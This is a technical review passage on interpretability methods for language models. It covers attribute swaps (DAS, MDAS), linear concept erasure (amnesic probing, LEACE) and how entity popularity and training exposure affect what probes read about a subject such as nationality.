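Only the methods trained on the model's answers after a swap clearly beat doing nothing, and the margin was small. DAS (distributed alignment search) changed the country of new cities in 84% of cases but kept their other attributes in only 30%. The multi-task version, MDAS, changed the country less often (66%) but kept the other attributes far more often (83%). All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, although language and continent were separable.

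The results for Nobel laureates come closest to a study of nationality. At layer 7, a linear probe correctly identified the country of birth for 63% of laureates not in its training data, but an MDAS swap at the same layer changed the model's answer to the other laureate's country in only 28% of cases. When the laureates had appeared in training and only the prompts were new, the swap worked in 73% of cases. The probe may have used cues that the model doesn't use, or the trained directions may have fitted particular people, since this version of the dataset has only 600 laureates.

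For cities, MDAS could change the country fairly often from layer 8 onward, but the share of other attributes that stayed unchanged after the swap rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. An attribute can therefore affect the answer at a layer where no tested method can change it without also changing many others.

### Newer results on the benchmark

*MIB* (2025), a wider benchmark of interpretability methods, ran the city task on newer models. DAS again did best. At the best layer in Gemma-2, it scored 85% for continent, 67% for country and 70% for language, and the Llama 3.1 scores were within three points. Half of the questions concern the swapped attribute, so doing nothing would again score about 50%. Features from sparse autoencoders gave no general advantage over the vector's ordinary coordinates. *SAEBench* (2025), which uses the same kind of swap to compare autoencoders,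 found that restoring the part of the vector an autoencoder fails to reconstruct often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. A newer method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) scored lower than DAS in all six comparisons for continent, country and language.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied which swaps succeed. They trained MDAS to isolate language in Llama-3.1-8B and found that only 14.3% of held-out swaps gave the right result. Within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, about 98% did. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at English, so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the method kept other attributes stable by collapsing the representation of language. This result also shows why a study should report swaps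 that require a new answer separately from those that don't.

### Erasing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses an attribute by removing it from the model's representation. They trained a linear probe to predict the attribute, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than guessing the most common label. They applied the procedure to the last layer of BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often BERT still produced the right word. Before erasure, its accuracy was 94% when the word was visible in the input.

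| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
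| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need. The probe finds them well above chance, yet deleting them does no harm, possibly because BERT uses them only in earlier layers. The random control is equally important, because erasing grammatical dependencies appears to do severe damage, but removing 738 random directions out of 768 does almost as much.

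Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with the damage from erasure; the rank correlation was about 0.09. But six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and raw accuracy isn't a fair measure when one label covers 86% of cases. Ranking the properties by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common label gives a correlation of 0.77. The phrase boundaries are still a good example of why a high probe score doesn't prove that the model uses a property, but the table doesn't show that probe scores are uninformative.

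Deleting hundreds of directions to remove one property is crude. *LEACE* (2023) showed that far fewer are enough. The paper proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. To erase nationality from linear readers, it is therefore enough to make the average vectors of Italians, Germans and everyone else coincide. The smallest change that does this is

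$$r(x) = x - S^{+}PS\,(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all people. The matrix $S$ rescales the vectors so that all directions vary equally and independently, $P$ picks out the directions that vary with the labels, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For 20 countries, this removes at most 19 directions.

*LEACE* repeated the BERT experiment for 18 parts of speech. Its formula removed 17 directions, while 20 rounds of the older procedure removed 360 and still left some information that a probe could detect. The layer where erasure did the most damage also changed, from layer 6 with the older procedure to layer 11 with the new one, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. An imprecise erasure can therefore mislead researchers about which layer matters most, as well as exaggerate the effect.

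These experiments concern grammar, but *RAVEL* includes a linear erasure method for entity attributes, called RLAP. It searches for the directions whose removal most impairs a linear probe's ability to recover the attribute. *RAVEL* then swapped those directions between entities. For laureates the method was not trained on, this changed the model's answer for country of birth in 9% of cases, compared with 28% for MDAS. For familiar laureates in new prompts, RLAP reached 67% and MDAS 73%, but RLAP disturbed the other attributes much more. The directions a probe needs may therefore differ from those that control the answer, though limited training data could also explain the poor transfer to new people.

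### Effects that aren't about the attribute

An intervention can change the answer merely because it gives the model a vector unlike any it normally receives. LRE edits carry this risk because they are longer than the derivation implies. Even a perfect swap carries it, because the result represents a city in Asia with all the other attributes of Paris. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the edit. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* that random vectors can sometimes shift a model's output more than vectors chosen to steer it.

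Chen and colleagues' experiments replaced whole entities, so they don't isolate an attribute, but they show that a shift in the right direction may not be specific to the question asked. One example replaces the software SLIB with JDeveloper, whose developer is Oracle Corporation and whose programming language is Java. They recorded how the replacement changed the model's vectors in questions about one relation, added that change to a question about the other, and compared the effect with that of actually replacing the name. In Llama-3.2-1B, this reproduced much of the shift between the two answers, with 49% less error than predicting no change. But most of the reproduced shift was common to both questions, such as a shift towards "Oracle Corporation" even when the question was about the language. The error in the part specific to each question grew by 11%.

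The scored answers also had very low probabilities, typically less than one in 10,000 in total for the small models. An experimenter should therefore test an edit on questions about several attributes, and check which answer the model gives as well as how the probabilities change.

Correlated attributes make both swaps and erasures ambiguous. If changing someone's country from Italy to Japan also changes the model's answer about native language, the swap may have been imprecise, or the model may have inferred the language from the new country. Swaps between Germans and Austrians avoid this problem because the language should stay the same. For erasures, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back as extra input and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for named entities but reached only 74% for grammatical dependencies, which suggests that erasing the dependencies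 had removed other information too. Erasing native language alone also helps in a nationality study. If this does as much harm as erasing nationality, the result doesn't show that the model uses nationality itself.

### Information that survives an erasure

If the answer doesn't change after an erasure, the model may still be using the attribute. Linear erasure makes the class averages equal, but a nonlinear function may still tell the classes apart. Suppose half of all Italians score +2 along some direction and half score −2, while everyone else scores 0. The averages are equal and a linear probe fails, but an MLP sublayer could still identify every Italian from the absolute value of the score.

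Erasure can also leave information within subgroups, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls conditional attribute leakage. For example, Italians might score above average among footballers and below average among scientists. These differences cancel in the overall average, so the erasure leaves both in place, and a model that uses the person's occupation could recover the country. Training a separate probe for each occupation would detect this.

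Later layers can also restore what an earlier erasure removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased the basic part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 points when they erased it from a higher layer. When the word was hidden from the model, the pattern reversed, and later layers recovered little after an early erasure. The recovery may come from the later layers' usual processing of nonlinear traces or of information from other positions, without other components responding to the loss to compensate for it.

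*LEACE* addresses this problem with concept scrubbing, which erases the attribute at every layer. Each erasure changes the input to the next layer, so the experimenter has to fit the erasures in order from the first layer up. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no visible effect. A cruder linear method raised the error to 3.24, which would have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech. The paper did not test attributes as narrow as nationality.

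### When to say that the model uses nationality

In the study of 1,000 people, the experimenter would already have a layer at which the probe clearly beats the name-only baseline. The remaining steps are:

1. Replace the whole vector at the end of the name with another person's. If the model doesn't switch to that person's country, the layer is too late for the other tests.
2. Train DAS or MDAS on swaps between some of the people and test it on others. Score only pairs from different countries, and report pairs that share a language separately.
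3. After each swap, also ask about occupation, year of birth and native language. Repeat everything with random changes of the same length.
4. Erase nationality at that layer and every later one, fitting the erasures in order. Compare the loss with the losses from erasing native language and from removing the same number of random directions.
5. Check the erased vectors with a nonlinear probe and with separate probes for each occupation.

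We can say that the model uses an attribute if the swap and the erasure both succeed. For example, the swap might produce the other person's country in 70% of new pairs, compared with 5% for random changes, and leave 90% of answers about occupation unchanged. The erasure might then lower accuracy on nationality questions from 95% to 30%, while the two comparison erasures leave it above 85%. The claim applies only to the layers and kinds of prompt tested.

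If only the swap succeeds, the model can use nationality in these directions but may normally rely on another copy. If only the erasure succeeds, the answer depends on something the erasure removed, which may not be nationality. If both fail but replacing the whole vector succeeds, the model may still use nationality in a nonlinear form, so the experimenter can report only that these linear methods found no evidence of use.

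## How popularity and training exposure change the readings

The 1,000 people in the nationality study might range from Joe Montana, who appears in many training documents, to minor politicians who appear in only a few. If a probe reads nationality less accurately for the politicians, the model may have learned less about them. The gap could also come from the word list, the choice of people or the probe's training data. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs a measure of how well known each subject is.

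### Page views, mentions and co-occurrences

The usual measure of popularity is how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. Page views are easy to obtain, but they measure how often people look a subject up, not how often the model has read about it. They should come from the period before the model's training data ends, because interest in a subject can jump later. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) gives Greenland as an example.

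If the training data is public, an experimenter can count mentions directly. Mozafari and colleagues did this for the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two open OLMo models. They compared mentions with page views for the 200 most and 200 least mentioned of 5,000 people. The rank correlation was 0.82 across both groups, though leaving out the people in the middle makes a correlation look stronger. Among the 200 least mentioned, the correlation was only 0.003. Page views can therefore separate famous people from obscure ones, but they barely indicate which of two obscure people appears more often in the training data.

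Counting mentions is hard because "Buffalo" can mean a city, an American football team or an animal, while "the team" can refer to the Buffalo Bills without naming them. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) links mentions in English Wikipedia to specific entities. In tests that retrieved many passages per entity, over 97% of the passages found through these links were about the right entity, compared with 84% for searches for the exact name and 27% for searches for any known alias, ignoring capital letters.

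A third measure counts how often the subject and the answer appear together. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on their linked text. The models' accuracy on factual questions followed this co-occurrence count more closely than it followed page views or mentions of the subject alone. An Argentinian footballer who spent a career in Italy may appear with "Italy" more often than with "Argentina", so for nationality it's better to count how often the subject appears with each of the 20 countries and compare the count for the right country with the highest count for a wrong one.

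Researchers also measure a subject's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, or the number of statements about it in Wikidata. *Think Before You Link* (2026) studied how well models match mentions to database entries, and found that performance dropped more for subjects with few language editions and sparse Wikidata entries than analyses of page views would suggest. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models factual questions and found page views more informative than language editions. Because the tasks differ, researchers should record several measures if they can.

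### Dividing subjects into bands

There is no agreed line between popular and rare subjects, as *TailNLG* (2026) notes, so a study has to state its cut-offs. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided entities by their number of Wikidata statements: fewer than 20 (62% of entities), 20 to 49 (33%), and 50 or more (5%). It sampled 200 from each band. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of facts it produced, was 0.24 in the lowest band, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.39 in the highest. The average is 0.30 if the bands count equally, but 0.26 if they are weighted by their real sizes. The same model's overall score therefore depends on the mix of subjects.

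The nationality study could use five bands of 200 people, with ten people from each country in every band and the same cut-offs for all countries. Otherwise, the most famous band might be mostly American, and a difference between bands could be a difference between countries. Page views are very unevenly distributed, so the cut-offs should grow by a constant factor, as in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 views a year. For each band, the study should report the accuracy of the probe and of the name-only probe, and the share of candidates who passed the knowledge filter. With 200 people per band and accuracy near 60%, the difference between two bands has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

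### Co-occurrence and linear maps

Linear relational embeddings (LREs) work much better for some relations than for others, and training exposure may be part of the reason. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) fitted LREs for 24 factual relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, they repeated the analysis at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, counting only the text the model had seen by then. For GPT-J, they had to use counts from whole documents.

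They judged the maps mainly by causality, the success rate of edits, because faithfulness can look high when a model gives the same answer to every question, as models often do early in training.

A relation's causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times its subjects and answers co-occurred (0.82) than with the separate frequencies of its subjects (0.66) or answers (0.59). Causality was consistently above 90% once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. This held even at early checkpoints, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than the length of training. The lower threshold in the larger OLMo model suggests that size helps too, but three models are too few to establish this.

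These thresholds apply to averages over a relation, so they can't be used to predict whether an attribute is readable for one person. A relation with 100 subjects could average 1,000 co-occurrences because five subjects have 19,620 each and the other 95 have only 20 each. Frequency is also not the only difference between relations. Countries and their capitals are common in text, but there are also few of them, which could itself make a linear map easier to find. A model may also have learned facts with low counts. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and causality was 44%, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples.

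Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression on one model's LRE scores and answer probabilities, then used it to estimate how often each answer appeared in the other model's training data. For GPT-J, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for estimates from answer probabilities and task accuracy alone. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

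### How much the model knows about a subject

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe to predict how many questions about a subject the model would answer correctly. They took the subject representation from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the network, rescaled each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the three vectors into one vector $z$. The prediction is

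$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned direction and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The target was the model's average accuracy on about five questions per subject, for 3,472 subjects, 20% of which they kept for testing.

Across six models, the probe's predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, compared with at most 0.32 for page views. Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few huge values dominate the correlation, but the probe still did better when Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of the views. The subject representation therefore reflects differences in knowledge that page views don't capture. The probe doesn't show which facts the vector holds, though, and its predictions may partly reflect types of subject on which the model tends to be accurate, such as football clubs.

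A version of the probe that used vocabulary projections gave similar results and shows why popularity affects the attributes rate. Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "nationality" raised the predicted accuracy, while number strings and word fragments such as "imi" lowered it. Subjects that the model has little information about tend to have more of these fragments near the top of their projections, and so fewer related words.

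Gottesman and Geva also changed exposure directly, by training LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time. Across 20 subjects, the model's accuracy on questions about the subject rose by an average of 0.16 and the probe's score by 0.18. Compared with a correlation across subjects, this is better evidence that exposure changes the representation, because it compares each subject with itself before and after the training.

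The extra training made the model worse at questions about other subjects, but the probe's scores for them barely moved. For 85 of these subjects, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24. When Gottesman and Geva moved the subject's vectors from an intermediate layer to the second-to-last one, skipping the layers in between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The facts were still in the representations, but the later layers were suppressing them.

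### Invented people with controlled exposure

Real people differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of exposure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented 100,000 people and trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. The attributes were drawn independently of the names, so a probe can't infer them from name patterns, which complicate nationality probes.

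Their name-only probe works as follows:

1. Feed the trained model a start token, a person's full name and an end token, with no other text.
2. Take the last-layer vector at the end token.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict each attribute from this vector. Keep the model's layers fixed, but allow a small low-rank adjustment to its input embeddings, since the model never saw bare names in training.

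This vector comes from one position after the name and only from the last layer, so the experiment can't show where in the network an attribute becomes readable.

They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The results depended heavily on how varied the biographies were:

| Biographies of each person in training | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
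|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The name-only probe's accuracy closely followed the accuracy on questions. A related probe, which read vectors at different points in a biography, helps explain why. With one biography per person, it identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had memorized the text but used the preceding sentences to recall the employer. With five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always right before the text had given any attributes, so the model recalled the employer from the person's name.

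The number of mentions alone is therefore a poor measure of exposure. In the first row of the table, the model was trained on each biography 540 times and could reproduce it, yet most attributes weren't readable from the name. Where training data is public, it would be useful to count the passages about a person after removing copies.

How readable a person's attributes are also depends on training text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The original group still had one biography per person, and the models were trained to answer questions only about celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and probes could better read that group's attributes from their names. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect. An obscure politician's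 nationality might therefore be readable partly because the training data describes famous politicians in many similar ways. But the models were small and the biographies very regular, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary language models.

### When different facts are learned

Relations can differ in exposure even when the subjects are equally famous. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested 160 facts at 40 points in the training of OLMo-7B. For relations they class as location-based, the model needed about 104 billion tokens of training before it ranked the correct answer's first token highest in 80% of cases. It needed about 293 billion for relations whose answer is a person's name, such as a film's director.

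In what they call factual knowledge probing, Hakimi and colleagues scored the model's answers to prompts and didn't train probes on its vectors, so the result doesn't show when the attributes became readable in the subject representation. They suggest that names take longer to learn because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which makes the right name harder to pick out. The correct name was often among the top ten candidates before it ranked first. The location group also includes sports and official languages, which have few possible answers. Training a new probe at every checkpoint, with the same number of possible answers for each relation, would be a better test of the representations.

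### Longer word lists

Famous subjects have longer candidate lists, which raises their attributes rate. If Montana's list has 1,200 tokens and a minor politician's has 300, random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would match 2.4% of the time for Montana and 0.6% for the politician. Montana's real advantage is probably larger, because its longer list also contains more words that are common in encyclopedias.

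One way to check whether list length affects the results is to use the same number of paragraphs for everyone, cut every list to the same number of tokens, and repeat the calculation with several random selections of Montana's paragraphs. If the gap between famous and obscure people shrinks, list length was causing part of it. Ranking the names of the 20 countries avoids the problem because that list is the same for everyone.

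### Who passes the knowledge filter

Keeping only the facts a model gives correctly removes many obscure subjects and can hide a real effect of popularity. Suppose a probe is right for 80% of people whose nationality the model gives correctly and 30% of the others, whether or not they are famous. If the model gives the correct nationality for 90% of famous people and 30% of obscure people, the probe scores 75% for famous people and 45% for obscure ones. After filtering, it scores 80% for both groups.

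The model may not have memorized the obscure facts that pass. Saynova and colleagues analyzed CounterFact and flagged 172 of the 365 known facts with low page views (47%) as ones the model may have answered correctly through shortcuts. They also flagged 338 of the 816 facts with higher page views (41%), so dropping obscure subjects wouldn't solve the problem of guessing.

A model that fails the filter may still have stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of a sample of Wikipedia pages. It counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it after reading the text that precedes it on the page. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without the text, it could reliably answer questions about 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored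 rare ones. The preceding text may have helped the model infer some answers rather than recall them, and the study tested only outputs. Still, a filter based on short questions probably excludes many rare facts that the model has stored.

In each band, the study should therefore also report the probe's accuracy for the people who fail.

### Names with more tokens

Tokenizers tend to split rare names into more pieces. Even in standard datasets, Barenholtz found that Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names of places and historical figures, with a median of three tokens. If obscure people's names have five tokens and famous people's have two, the obscure group's curve may rise at a later layer simply because assembling the name takes more layers.

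An experimenter can compare famous and obscure people whose names have the same number of tokens. If the delay disappears, name length probably caused it. It also helps to record how often the exact form of the name appears in the training data. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps this count separate from the count of mentions of the entity. For example, Bob Dylan is famous, but text rarely calls him by his birth name, Robert Zimmerman.

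### Popularity as a clue to the attribute

A probe may also pick up a subject's popularity and predict the attribute from that. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of a country's area and its number of mentions in OLMo's training data. Early in training, models asked which of two countries is larger tended to choose the one mentioned more often in their training data. This tendency was much weaker in models trained on text that mentioned all countries about equally often.

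A probe for area could likewise score well by detecting how common a country's name is. A researcher can check for this by predicting the attribute from the logarithm of the mention count alone and measuring how much the probe improves on that prediction. For nationality, using the same mix of countries in every band removes most of this clue.

### Training on famous people and testing on obscure ones

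A probe trained on famous people may fail on obscure ones even if their vectors hold the same attribute. The probe may have learned to rely on details that the model stores only for famous people, such as the teams they played for. Vector length could also contribute, since Cheang and colleagues cite evidence that entities mentioned more often in training tend to have longer vectors. Scaling all vectors to the same length before training the probe removes this difference. Word frequency may have other effects too, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that rare words occupy less varied regions of BERT's embedding space.

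To find out how much the training group matters, train separate probes on equal numbers of famous and obscure people and test each on new people from both groups. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Probe and training group | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Main probe, 400 famous people | 84% | 52% |
| Main probe, 400 obscure people | 73% | 66% |
| Main probe, 200 of each | 82% | 65% |
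| Name-only probe, 200 of each | 58% | 57% |

A probe trained on obscure people is right about nationality for 66% of them (second row), which shows that their vectors reveal more about nationality than their names do. The first row alone doesn't show this because its probe was trained on the wrong group, which accounts for 14 points of that row's 32-point gap. The remaining 18 points are a better estimate of how much less readable nationality is for obscure people, provided the two groups have the same mix of countries and similar name lengths.
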